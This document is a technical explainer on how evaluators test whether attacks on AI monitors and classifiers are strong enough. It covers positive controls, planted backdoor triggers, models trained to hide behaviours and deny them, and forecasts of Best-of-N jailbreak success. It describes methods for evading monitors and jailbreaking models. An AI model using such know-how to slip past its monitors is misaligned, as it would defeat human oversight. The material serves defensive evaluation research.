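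Training this network against attacks made it more robust. In the 35 cases that Reluplex solved both with and without this training, the smallest successful change was 4.2 times as large after training, and the change the attack found was still within about 11% of it. HotFlip, by contrast, collapsed on review sentences. This may be because pixels can change gradually, so gradients are a better guide for images than for text, where the attacker must jump from one character or word to another.

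*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) checks every test image for another digit classifier and proves that an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.1 can fool it on exactly 4.38% of them. The same method found more failures than a strong gradient attack across the networks tested, some with more than 100,000 ReLU units.

Some scores that look like certificates are only estimates. Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, paired attacks with CLEVER, a popular score that uses random samples around an image to estimate a safe distance. CLEVER performed worse than they expected, and it does not guarantee that the true distance is larger than its estimate.

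### Why certificates have not replaced attacks

The bounds get looser as networks get deeper. Vorobyov and Ilyushin compared a tighter method with one that uses IBP for some of the intermediate ranges. The two methods' lower bounds were nearly identical for a two-layer network but differed by 5.6 for four layers and by 792 for six. Modern language models have dozens of layers. Tighter methods need more memory, and exact methods can take exponential time in the worst case.

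Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that their method doesn't carry over to transformers, because there is no general limit on how much a transformer's output can change in response to a small change in its input. Tokenizers are another obstacle, since a single character edit can change how the text splits into tokens.

Which certified text model is the largest depends on what counts as certification. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends certificates through the layers of transformers at the scale of BERT-tiny and GPT-2, but these certificates cover what parts of the model do, not whether a monitor catches harm. *CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to LLMs, and its guarantee covers only a limited number of changed tokens. A limited literature search found no deterministic certificate that covers every layer of a text classifier with a billion or more parameters.

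In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to certify only the last step of a monitor based on Llama 3.1 8B, which turns the model's final activations into a score. They drew boxes around the activations of 10,000 toxic texts and calculated the lowest score anywhere in each box. Every set of boxes contained points that the monitor wouldn't flag. But some of those points may not correspond to any text that a person could write, so the result doesn't prove that an evading input exists. A certificate would also have covered few new toxic texts, because a single box for the Llama monitor contained only 23% of them.

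Even a tight certificate for a huge model would cover only the edits that someone had defined. A user can reword a whole request, reorder it or put it in a story, and the result may share few words with the original. Allowing more edits doesn't solve this, because some edits change what the request means. "How do I pick a lock?" is one word away from "How do I pick a book?", so a certificate that covered every one-word change to the lock question would also prove that the monitor flags the book question. Synonym lists avoid that mistake, but they leave out most of the ways a person could ask the same thing.

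## How can an evaluator check that an attack is strong enough?

An evaluator can run the attack on a target that is known to have a failure and see whether the attack finds it. Researchers tried this test on 13 flawed evaluations of image classifiers, and it exposed 11. However, a planted failure may be easier or harder to find than a natural one, so an attack that passes the test may still be too weak.

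### Positive controls

An evaluator can test an attack by running it on a monitor with known failures. This is a positive control, like running a blood test on a sample that certainly contains the disease. Without one, a search that finds no failures could just mean that the attack is too weak. The share of the known failures that the attack finds is an estimate of its power.

In the invented spam filter example, 400 of the 1,000 messages had an evading version and the attack found one for 100 of them, so its power was 25%. A real evaluator can't calculate this figure, because they know only how many evading versions the attack found. The small classifiers in the previous section were an exception, because researchers could try every permitted edit. For larger classifiers, the evaluator has to create test cases that are guaranteed to have an evading version, then run the attack on them with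 the same settings and budget as in the real evaluation.

Planting more failures gives a more precise estimate of an attack's power. An attack that finds 19 of 20 planted failures has an estimated power of 95%, but the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 75%. If it finds 190 of 200, the estimate is the same and the interval extends down only to about 91%.

### The binarization test

Zimmermann and colleagues plant a failure by replacing only the last layer of a classifier. The earlier layers, called the feature extractor, turn an image into a list of numbers, and the last layer turns those numbers into a label. In most of their tests, an attacker could change each pixel by up to about 3% of its range. For each of 512 images, the test works as follows:

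1. Make 999 random variations of the image that stay slightly inside the permitted limit, and usually one variation right at the limit.
2. Run them all through the original feature extractor.
3. Train a new last layer that gives one label to the image and its 999 inner variations, and the other label to the variation at the limit. If no layer can separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the new classifier, starting from the original image. At least one permitted change now flips the label, and the attack passes if it finds any change that does.
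5. Try 400 random variations and record how often one of them flips the label.

The last step shows how hard the test is. If random guessing does about as well as the attack, passing the test is not evidence that the search is good. This comparison is also useful outside the binarization test. *Claudini* included random baselines, as did Ben-Tov and Sharif. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that on one model, a gradient-guided attack did no better than a version that used random numbers instead of gradients.

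Keeping the feature extractor matters because defences usually interfere with attacks there, for example by making gradients useless. Planting a failure in an unrelated, undefended classifier would not reveal this interference.

### What the test caught and missed

Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%, and the original evaluations of 11 of the 13 published defences scored below it. All 13 evaluations were flawed, because stronger attacks had already broken most of these defences and the researchers broke the rest themselves. The test therefore detected 85% of a set of flawed evaluations, which doesn't mean that 85% of all published evaluations are flawed.

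In one case, the original attack found a label-flipping change for only 4% of images. The researchers inspected the code and found that part of the network was changing its behaviour during the attack. After they fixed this and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack found a label-flipping change for 100% of images. On the real defence, the classifier's accuracy under attack fell from about 60% to at most 1%.

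Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked, but the evaluation code directed it away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test can't detect this error because the new classifier always labels the starting image correctly. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy to expose a weak attack.

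An evaluator can make the test harder by adding inner variations or by moving the decision boundary closer to the planted image. Zimmermann and colleagues tried this with three attacks on the same defence. The attacks had reduced the real classifier's accuracy to 32%, 8% and 0.7%. All three would have looked equally good on an easy version of the test, but as it got harder, the scores of the two weaker attacks dropped while the strongest stayed at 100%.

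One recommended method is to start with the hardest version of the test, relax it until the attack succeeds almost every time, and then check that random search does much worse. This is reasonable for a pass-or-fail check, but the final score isn't a fair estimate of the attack's power, because the evaluator has adjusted the test to suit the attack. To estimate power, the evaluator needs to fix the difficulty before running the attack.

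The method looks well suited to probes, since many of them are just a last layer that reads a language model's activations. A linear probe that reads 4,096 activations can fit any labeling of up to 4,097 texts, barring coincidences in the activations. So an evaluator could choose one permitted rewording of a harmful request and train a new probe to miss it while flagging thousands of others. Random search would show whether too many other rewordings also get through. Zimmermann and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so it is unclear how well this would work for text.

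### Attacks that ignore the monitor

Some defences pair a classifier with a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. An attack on such a system has to fool the classifier without triggering the detector. Similarly, an attacker who wants a harmful answer from a monitored chatbot has to get the model to comply without triggering the monitor.

Zimmermann and colleagues use a regular test and an inverted one. In the regular test, they redraw the planted image until they get one that the detector doesn't flag, so they know there is a change that fools the classifier and goes undetected. But the detector may rarely flag anything in this artificial problem, in which case an attack could pass the test while ignoring the detector. In the inverted test, the attack must find a change that fools the classifier and that the detector flags.

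Suppose an attack isn't designed to evade the detector, and the detector flags 70% of the attack's images. The attack would score at most about 30% on the regular test and about 70% on the inverted one, so it can't pass both. One published evaluation, whose attack targeted only the classifier, shows this pattern, with scores of 26% and 63%. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote an attack that was also designed to make its images look normal to the detector. This attack scored 99% and cut the defence's accuracy under attack from 99% to below 12%.

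Evaluators of monitors can easily make this mistake because they often already have attacks that work on the unmonitored model. Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks of this kind against their probe.

### Guaranteed solutions for text

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues used brute force to build positive controls for text attacks. Two leading attacks of the time, ARCA and GBDA, had made the chatbot Vicuna produce toxic words in at most 8% and 1% of cases, respectively. The researchers wanted to know whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were too weak.

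Researchers took passages from Wikipedia and put up to a million different short strings in front of each. The language model GPT-2 then predicted what came next. For some passages the prediction was nearly always the same, but about one string in a million led to something else. Each attack then had to find any string that made GPT-2 produce that rare output.

| Tokens the attack could use | Solved by ARCA | Solved by GBDA |
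|---|---|---|
| Same number as brute force | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Even with ten times as many tokens, both attacks missed most of the solutions. If one string in a million works, a million random guesses have about a 63% chance of finding one, so random guessing with that many queries would have beaten both attacks.

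Carlini and colleagues concluded that the failed attacks on Vicuna were no evidence of robustness, and they conjectured that better text attacks would succeed. The later comparison by Boreiko and colleagues supported this conjecture. In it, random search with a handwritten template succeeded on 89% of requests across ten language models. The low pass rates in the table describe two attacks from 2023, so an evaluator shouldn't apply them to current attacks.

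### Later attacks on similar tests

Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, tested newer attacks on a related problem with a known solution. They fed random strings of one to ten tokens to a small language model, recorded its output, and used each attack to try to recover the input. When the attacks had the model's full set of scores for the next token, ARCA recovered 10.1% of the strings and GCG 11.8%, with similar limits on running time. SODA, the researchers' own attack, recovered 79.5%. When the attacks had only 25 tokens of output text, SODA recovered 3.6%, GCG 1.7% and ARCA 1.6%.

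This test is stricter than the one Carlini and colleagues used, because only the exact original string counts. An attack fails even if it finds a different string that produces the same text, so GCG's low score doesn't mean that it would miss most evading inputs. The jump from 11.8% to 79.5% still shows how much room there was for a better search algorithm.

SODA's power also depended heavily on the length of the hidden string:

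| Model | 2 tokens | 4 tokens | 6 tokens | 8 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (33 million parameters) | 100% | 99.4% | 95.9% | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 100% | 98.9% | 71.4% | 10.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3 billion) | 99.6% | 74.1% | 14.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

An evaluator who measured power with four-token strings would badly misjudge it for ten-token strings. The control should be as long as the inputs in the real evaluation and run on the same model.

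### Planted triggers and hidden behaviours

Contests with planted backdoors are positive controls on a larger scale. A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger phrase sets off. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest in which the organisers trained 1,000 triggers into a language model, ten for each of 100 outputs. Contestants saw all the outputs but only a fifth of the triggers, and had to find the rest.

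The public GCG code scored 0.068 out of 1 for producing the right outputs, while the winning team's version scored 0.987. A tester who ran only the public code might have concluded that the model had hardly any backdoors, even though a better version of the same algorithm could trigger nearly all of the hidden behaviours.

Most of the winning team's triggers weren't the planted ones. Their similarity to the planted triggers was 0.167, and random sentences of the right general type would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same gap and suggests, without testing this, that the gap grows with model size.

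For someone testing a monitor, an unplanned evading input is as bad as a planted one, so finding either should count as a success. But the unplanned triggers also show that the control was easier than it looked, because the organisers had planted ten solutions for each output and the model had many more. If the real monitor has only a few evading inputs, a score of 0.987 on a target that has many would greatly overstate the attack's power.

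An audit method's power to find a given kind of failure also depends on how the model learned it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then looked for the behaviours. It did better on models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents than on models that had learned it from demonstrations, and more thorough training against confessing made the search harder still.

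### Warning signs in the attack itself

Before building a control, an evaluator can look for signs that the attack malfunctioned. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) proposes six automatic checks for gradient-guided attacks. Most have a natural equivalent for text monitors, shown in the last column.

| Problem | Sign in a gradient-guided attack | Equivalent for a text monitor |
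|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the calculation fails | The same |
| Unstable scores | Tiny random changes shift the loss by 10% or more on average | The same text gets different scores on different runs |
| Discarded success | The attack found a successful input but returned a failed one | The query log contains an evading input that the program didn't report |
| Unfinished search | The last ten steps still made at least 1% of the total progress | The suspicion score was still falling when the budget ran out |
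| Wrong target | The attack fools a stand-in model but not the real one | The attack works on the model alone but not with the monitor |
| Failure without limits | The attack fails even when it may change the input as much as it likes | The attack can't produce any unflagged text, even a harmless one |

An especially easy check is to let the attack replace every word and ignore meaning. The search space then contains many harmless sentences that the monitor lets through. If the attack can't find any of them, its search is too weak, and its failure under tighter rules is not evidence that the monitor is robust.

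Pintor and colleagues applied the checks to seven published defences. Every original evaluation set off at least one warning. After the researchers fixed the problems, accuracy under attack fell from 32–95% to 0–9%. For one defence, raising the number of attack steps from 10 to 100 reduced accuracy from 48% to 0%. The checks gave no warnings for two evaluations that the researchers considered sound.

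The four most popular Python libraries for such attacks all had versions of a standard attack that returned the last input they tried, even if an earlier one had worked. An evaluator using them could therefore have reported that no failure existed when the attack had found one.

These checks catch only known problems. Pintor and colleagues compare them to software tests, which can find bugs but can't show that a program has none. If two changes work only when made together, as with the two-detector monitor, a greedy search might miss them yet finish normally, without setting off most of these warnings.

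### Comparing an attack with the best of many

An evaluator can also compare the attack with every other attack available. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient-guided attacks on image classifiers, allowing each at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. For each image, they recorded the smallest successful change that any attack found. An attack's optimality score measures how close its results come to these smallest changes.

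Suppose the best attacks fool a classifier on image A with a change of size 1 and on image B with a change of size 3. The scale ends at 3, the smallest size at which these attacks fool the classifier on both images. An attack's score on an image is 3 minus the size of the change it needs, so the best attacks score 2 on A and 0 on B. Another attack that needs a change of size 2 on A and fails on B scores 1 on A and 0 on B. Its optimality is its total score divided by the best attacks' total, which is 1/2, or 50%.

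An evaluator can't learn much about an attack's strength from its name, such as APGD or GCG, because implementations of the same attack can perform very differently. APGD scored 90.9% in its original version and 26% in a popular library. The library restarted the search five times instead of once, which used up the budget before the attack could look for smaller changes. On a larger set of images, though, the original scored 36% and 39% in two tests where another library's version scored 96% and 97%, apparently because the two used different loss functions. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, advise evaluators to inspect an implementation before relying on it.

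No attack averaged 100%, so even the best one missed something that another found. But the combined record is only the best known result, so if all 102 implementations missed the same small change, an attack could score 100% and still be far from the worst case. A planted failure avoids this problem because the evaluator knows the failure exists whether or not any attack can find it.

### When planted failures mislead

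If the planted failures used as a control are easier to find than natural ones, the evaluator will underestimate how many failures exist. In the spam filter example, the attack found evading versions of 100 messages, only 25% of the 400 that have one. If it also finds 80% of the planted failures, the evaluator will estimate that just 100/0.8 = 125 messages have an evading version.

Planted failures can be too easy to find for reasons that are hard to foresee. One team in the backdoor contest found triggers for unrelated outputs much faster by starting from a known trigger. The planted triggers evidently shared some structure that natural failures may lack. The test model may also be easier to attack than the real one. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reports that GCG generally needed longer strings or more steps once developers had hardened a model,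 and HotFlip's effectiveness on one task fell from about 62% to 8% after the model was trained against it.

Positive controls can also be too hard. Four of the improved attacks that Zimmermann and colleagues examined scored below 95% on the binarization test, even though each had broken the real defence. The real defence had many natural failures to find, while the test usually planted only one. A successful attack on the real monitor therefore still counts even if the attack fails a positive control. But when an attack that fails the control finds nothing on the real monitor, that result is only weak evidence of robustness.

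The measured power of an attack can vary widely between tasks. When ARCA controlled the text near the end of the prompt, it made GPT-2 produce toxic phrases in 84% of cases, so its power on that task was at least 84%. On the one-in-a-million targets, also on GPT-2, its power was 11.1%. SODA's results varied less, with 95.7% of short passages from children's stories recovered and 79.5% of random strings.

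An evaluator can partly check an attack's strength by planting failures of several difficulties in the final, hardened version of the monitor and reporting what fraction the attack finds at each difficulty. If the attack finds 95% of the common planted failures and 10% of the rare ones, then a search that finds no other failures is decent evidence that the monitor has no common failures, but almost no evidence that it has no rare ones.

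Natural failures can also serve as controls. Suppose human testers have found evading versions of 50 messages, and an automated attack that has never seen their work succeeds on 30 of those messages. Its estimated power is 60% for messages that human testers can disguise. This method doesn't rely on artificial, planted failures, but the estimate is probably too high for the monitor as a whole, because messages that are easy for people to disguise are likely to be easier for the attack.

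## Can results from a small budget predict what a large budget would find?

If an attack makes independent random attempts, its results after 100 attempts per request can predict its success rate after 1,000 attempts to within a few percentage points. Longer forecasts depend on how many very hard requests there are, which is difficult to learn from a small test. A forecast also applies only to the attack that produced the data, and a stronger attack may succeed far more often than the forecast suggests.

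### Why success grows with repeated attempts

Many attacks are partly random. The attacker changes the request at random, or the model samples its answer at random, so an attack that fails once may succeed later. If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 1%, this chance is 63% after 100 attempts and over 99.99% after 1,000.

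The average success rate over many requests grows more slowly, because some requests are much harder than others. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success on half of the requests and a 0.1% chance on the rest. The average success rate is then 33% after 10 attempts, 55% after 100 and 82% after 1,000. By 100 attempts, the attack has succeeded on nearly all of the easy requests, so nearly all further gains come from the hard ones.

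Hughes, Price and colleagues measured how an attack's success rate grows with the number of attempts in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), using 159 harmful requests. Their attack makes random small changes to a request and sends one version after another until the model gives a harmful answer. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. Sending each request once, unchanged, worked on 0.6%.

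They found that the success rate roughly follows

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b),

where log is the natural logarithm, a sets the starting level and b sets how fast success grows. A curve through the two Claude results has a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28. It gives 62% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000.

Hughes and colleagues also tested forecasts by fitting the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the success rate at 10,000. For text attacks, the average error was 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for models on which the attack eventually reached a very high success rate.

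### Where the power law comes from

For any single request, the chance that all N attempts fail shrinks exponentially as N grows. But the average of this chance across requests follows a power law, which falls much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) prove in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that, under mild assumptions, this happens exactly when enough requests have a per-attempt success probability p close to zero. More precisely, the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1).

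Llama 3 8B was an exception in the data from Hughes and colleagues because attack success grew faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the attack could succeed on every request within its budget, so the test set had no long tail of nearly impossible requests.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this idea into a forecasting formula. They assume that p varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. Its density is

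p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β),

where α and β set the shape and B(α, β) makes the total probability equal 1. A smaller α means that more requests are nearly impossible.

To find the share of requests on which all N attempts fail, multiply this density by (1 − p)^N and add up over all values of p. The multiplication only changes the exponent of (1 − p) from β − 1 to β + N − 1, so the sum is another B function:

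1 − ASR@N = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β).

For large N, the right-hand side is close to a constant times N^(−α). An evaluator who has measured the success rate at a small budget n doesn't need to know the constant, because it cancels out:

1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

When the attack success rate (ASR) is near 100%, −log(ASR) is almost equal to 1 − ASR, so this formula matches the empirical law with b = α.

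### A worked forecast

Suppose an attack succeeds on 20% of requests within 100 attempts, and the fitted α is 0.4. After 10,000 attempts, the share of requests that still resist should be

0.8 × (100/10,000)^0.4 ≈ 0.127,

so the forecast is a success rate of about 87%. A result that looked fairly reassuring at 100 attempts becomes alarming for anyone who expects persistent attackers.

The same formula can be turned round to ask how many attempts an attacker needs. Feng and colleagues call the answer Budget@τ, the number of attempts per request at which the success rate reaches a target τ:

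N ≈ n × [(1 − ASR@n)/(1 − τ)]^(1/α).

The table starts from 20% success at 100 attempts and shows how much depends on α.

| α | Forecast success at 10,000 attempts | Budget@90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 102,400 |
| 0.4 | 87% | 18,100 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 6,400 |

Feng and colleagues say in one passage that success grows quickly when α is small, but their formula implies that it grows slowly. The table also shows why the required budget is harder to forecast than the success rate. Moving α from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the forecast success rate by 12 points but divides the required budget by 16.

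The shortcut is accurate only when n is much larger than β. In this example, a 20% success rate after 100 attempts implies a β of about 134, so the condition fails. The exact Beta formula gives 82% success at 10,000 attempts, compared with the shortcut's 87%, and a Budget@90% of about 42,000, compared with the shortcut's 18,100. The largest β that Feng and colleagues found in their data was about 16, so the shortcut was much more reliable there.

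### How accurate the Beta forecasts were

Feng and colleagues tested three attacks on two models, with two judges deciding whether each answer was harmful. For each of the 12 combinations, they used results from 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts per request. The average error was 1.66 percentage points and the largest was 6.05.

A simpler method had an average error of 12.04 points. It treats the share of successful attempts on each request as that request's true probability of success, so it predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never produce one. The Beta model instead uses the whole set of requests to estimate how many of these requests have a small but nonzero chance of success.

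Nine of the 12 Beta forecasts were too low, which makes a system look safer than it is. The forecasts by Hughes and colleagues were also too low for the more vulnerable models.

The attack that does better on the first attempt can also be the weaker one at a large budget. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM, an attack that uses a specially trained language model, did better on the first attempt than random changes to the text. The random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM. The fitted value of α was 0.37 for the random changes and 0.16 for ADV-LLM.

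### Getting more from a small test

Many researchers plot success against attempts on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line to larger budgets. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why this often works badly. The success rates at 10, 50 and 100 attempts come from the same data, so their errors are correlated, but ordinary regression treats the rates as independent and equally precise. A power law may also appear only at budgets larger than those tested. Some of the fitted lines predicted success rates above 100%.

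Kazdan and colleagues fit a Beta distribution directly to the number of successes on each task, much as Feng and colleagues do. They also give more attempts to the tasks with the fewest successes so far, because the forecast depends on the hard tasks. Whether each attempt at an easy task has a 25% or 75% chance of success hardly affects a forecast for 1,000 attempts, since at least one success is almost certain either way. On maths problems, programming problems and harmful requests, this method's forecasts came closest to the results from 10,000 attempts per task.

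Adding requests can help more than adding attempts per request. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 requests. An evaluator with only 159 requests can't spread the attempts that widely and has to use the remaining budget on more attempts at each request.

### Does the curve keep its shape?

Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the success rate doesn't follow a fixed power law. Biroli borrows a model from the physics of glass, in which particles sit in traps and escape when random thermal motion carries them over a barrier. When the model is applied to attacks, each request has an average barrier E, and an attempt succeeds with probability about e^(−E). A barrier of 3 gives a 5% chance of success, and a barrier of 7 gives 0.09%.

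In this model, barriers across requests roughly follow a bell curve. This makes extremely hard requests rarer than under the Beta model, so the exponent rises slowly as the budget grows. In experiments on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at N = 2 to above 2 at budgets between 100 and 1,000. A rising exponent would explain why forecasts based on a fixed exponent tend to be too low.

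Biroli fitted both models to results from up to 100 random variations of each request, then compared their forecasts with results from 10,000 variations. The trap model's estimate of the share of requests for which every variation failed was typically off by a factor of about 1.2. The Beta model's estimate was off by a factor of 1.7 on one language model and almost 2 on another.

This is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but fitting the model doesn't save work. Biroli sampled 300 answers to each of the 100 variations to fit the trap model, or 30,000 answers per request, while the result the model predicted took only 10,000.

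Near N = 1,000, the measured failure rate began to fall exponentially, much faster than either model predicts. Biroli attributes this to the small test set of 400 requests. Once the attack has succeeded on nearly all of them, the average depends on the hardest request, and the chance of failing on any one request always falls exponentially with N. A larger set would probably contain even harder requests, so the exponential fall would start at a larger N.

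Two checks support this explanation. When Biroli drew smaller random sets from the 400 requests, the exponential fall began earlier. With a stricter judge, which made every request harder, the fall hadn't begun by 10,000 attempts.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) explain exponential behaviour differently in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*. They argue that a strong attack can have some minimum chance of succeeding on even the safest requests. If that minimum is 1%, at most 0.99^N of the requests can resist N attempts, however large the test set is. A weak attack has no such minimum, so the power law remains.

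Each explanation could be right for different attacks. Biroli tested random noise and random character changes, while Halder and colleagues first used methods such as GCG to find text that made harmful answers more likely, then sampled many answers. An evaluator can tell the explanations apart by enlarging the test set. If the exponential fall then starts later, the smaller set was causing it. If it starts at the same point, the attack probably has a minimum chance of success on every request.

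### Requests that never fail, and judges that do

In the basic Beta model, every request has a chance p above zero of evading the monitor on each attempt, so the success rate always approaches 100% as the budget grows. The model therefore assumes that an evading input exists for every request, but whether one exists is the question that matters most for a worst-case claim. If a monitor flags every version of a request that the attack can produce, p is exactly 0 and more attempts won't help.

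Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which the attack can never succeed on a share π of the requests, so its success rate levels off at 1 − π. A small test can't distinguish these requests from very hard ones. A request that the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking on each attempt has a 99% chance of surviving 100 attempts. The estimate of π therefore depends on the assumed distribution of per-attempt success probabilities near zero, where there are hardly any data.

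Errors by the judge can instead make the risk look too high. If a judge wrongly labels one in 1,000 harmless answers as harmful, a safe request has a 63% chance of appearing to fail within 1,000 attempts. The resulting curve may look like a smooth increase in risk.

False positives from the judge are a serious problem in practice. A human audit of Biroli's data found that only 14% of the answers the main judge flagged on one model were actually harmful, compared with 79% of those the stricter judge flagged. Hughes and colleagues checked every apparent success by hand, which is much easier for a few hundred successes than for a million attempts.

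### Forecasting the most dangerous request

The methods so far repeat attempts at a fixed set of requests. But once a company releases a model, users will send far more distinct queries than any test contains. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict from a small sample how dangerous the worst query in a much larger set will be.

One forecasting method measures the probability, however small, that each query produces a particular harmful output, so a test in which nothing goes wrong still yields useful numbers. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, suggests how the largest of these probabilities should grow with the number of queries. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. Under the method's assumptions, −log Q(n) follows a power law in n, so each tenfold increase in the number of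 queries multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor.

Suppose Q is one in a million for 100 queries and one in 10,000 for 1,000 queries. The exponent of ten has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the forecasts are as follows.

| Number of queries | Exponent of ten | Forecast for the most dangerous query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.00 | 0.0001% |
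| 1,000 | 4.00 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten highest values in the test. When they used 900 queries about dangerous chemicals and biological substances to predict the maximum among 90,000, 86% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across a wider range of test sizes. The method underestimated the maximum 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted the whole distribution instead of its extreme end did so 72% of the time.

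A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten may be good enough to warn a developer that a rare failure is likely to appear, but it is too rough to certify that one won't. The forecasts also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test and that attackers don't adapt to the model.

An evaluator could use a monitor's suspicion scores in the same way as these probabilities, recording the lowest scores among 1,000 harmful inputs to estimate the lowest score among a million. That would use more information than a count of failures, but none of these studies tested the idea on a monitor.

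### Estimating what a search has yet to find

An older method estimates the chance of finding something new without assuming any particular curve. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If f kinds of thing have each appeared exactly once in N random observations, the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is about f/N.

Suppose 10,000 random attempts on a monitor have exposed 50 kinds of failure, 12 of them only once. The Good-Turing estimate is 12/10,000, so the next attempt has about a 0.12% chance of exposing a new kind. If all 50 kinds had appeared many times, the estimate would be close to zero.

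The estimate measures how quickly this search is still finding new failures. It doesn't measure how serious the undiscovered failures are, and it is nearly useless when the search has found nothing. In that case f = 0, so the estimate is zero even after a single attempt, and a null result needs a confidence bound instead.

Software testers have a similar problem with fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to look for crashes. In 2020, Böhme and Falk reported from experiments on almost 300 programs that a tester with twice as many machines could find the known bugs in half the time. But finding linearly more new bugs in the same time took exponentially more machines.

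Suppose one bug turns up once in 1,000 inputs, another once in 2,000, another once in 4,000, and so on. Each further bug then takes about twice as many inputs to find as the last. Doubling the budget finds the familiar bugs much faster but adds only about one new bug. A search for rare evading inputs could behave the same way, so a long period without discoveries may mean only that the next one will take many more inputs to find.

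Good-Turing estimates also assume that every attempt comes from the same distribution. A search that builds on its own discoveries breaks this assumption. One lucky find can lead it into a region full of new failures, just after the estimate has suggested that few remain.

### How masked gradients misled CLEVER

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the CLEVER score, which applies extreme value theory to image classifiers to measure their robustness without depending on any particular attack. The score did badly in the tests by Siedel and colleagues.

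CLEVER uses the same idea as the certificates for character edits. It calculates a safe distance by dividing the classifier's margin by the most that the margin could fall per unit of change. For an image, that divisor is the margin's steepest slope anywhere nearby.

Random sampling near the image almost always misses the point where the slope is steepest, so CLEVER measures the slope at many points and fits a curve to the largest values. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of such methods, describes this curve as a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper limit. CLEVER uses that limit as its estimate of the steepest slope.

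*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows how this can go wrong. Some defences make the gradient close to zero in most places without removing the classifier's mistakes. The score is then like a staircase, flat almost everywhere but with a sudden drop at the edge of each step. CLEVER estimates the safe distance from gradients at random points. Those points land on the flat parts, so the estimate is large even though an attacker only needs to reach the next edge.

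More samples from the flat parts wouldn't fix the estimate, because those samples contain no sign of the drop. Goodfellow objected more generally that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound".

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) is a response from CLEVER's developers. If a defence transforms the image in a way that has no usable gradient, their new version uses an approximate gradient for that step. This lets CLEVER handle more kinds of defence, but the evaluator has to know which part of the system is hiding the gradient.

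### A forecast covers only one attack

Even a perfect forecast applies only if the attacker keeps using the same method. Random attempts that don't learn from earlier ones fit this assumption well. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods that use feedback from previous attempts, and Biroli excludes GCG and PAIR. If feedback from a monitor's scores raises p during an attack, a forecast that assumes a constant p will probably be too low.

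The fitted numbers also change with the attack. Biroli's estimates of the same model's barriers fell when the random noise became stronger. An evaluator therefore can't reuse one attack's α for another.

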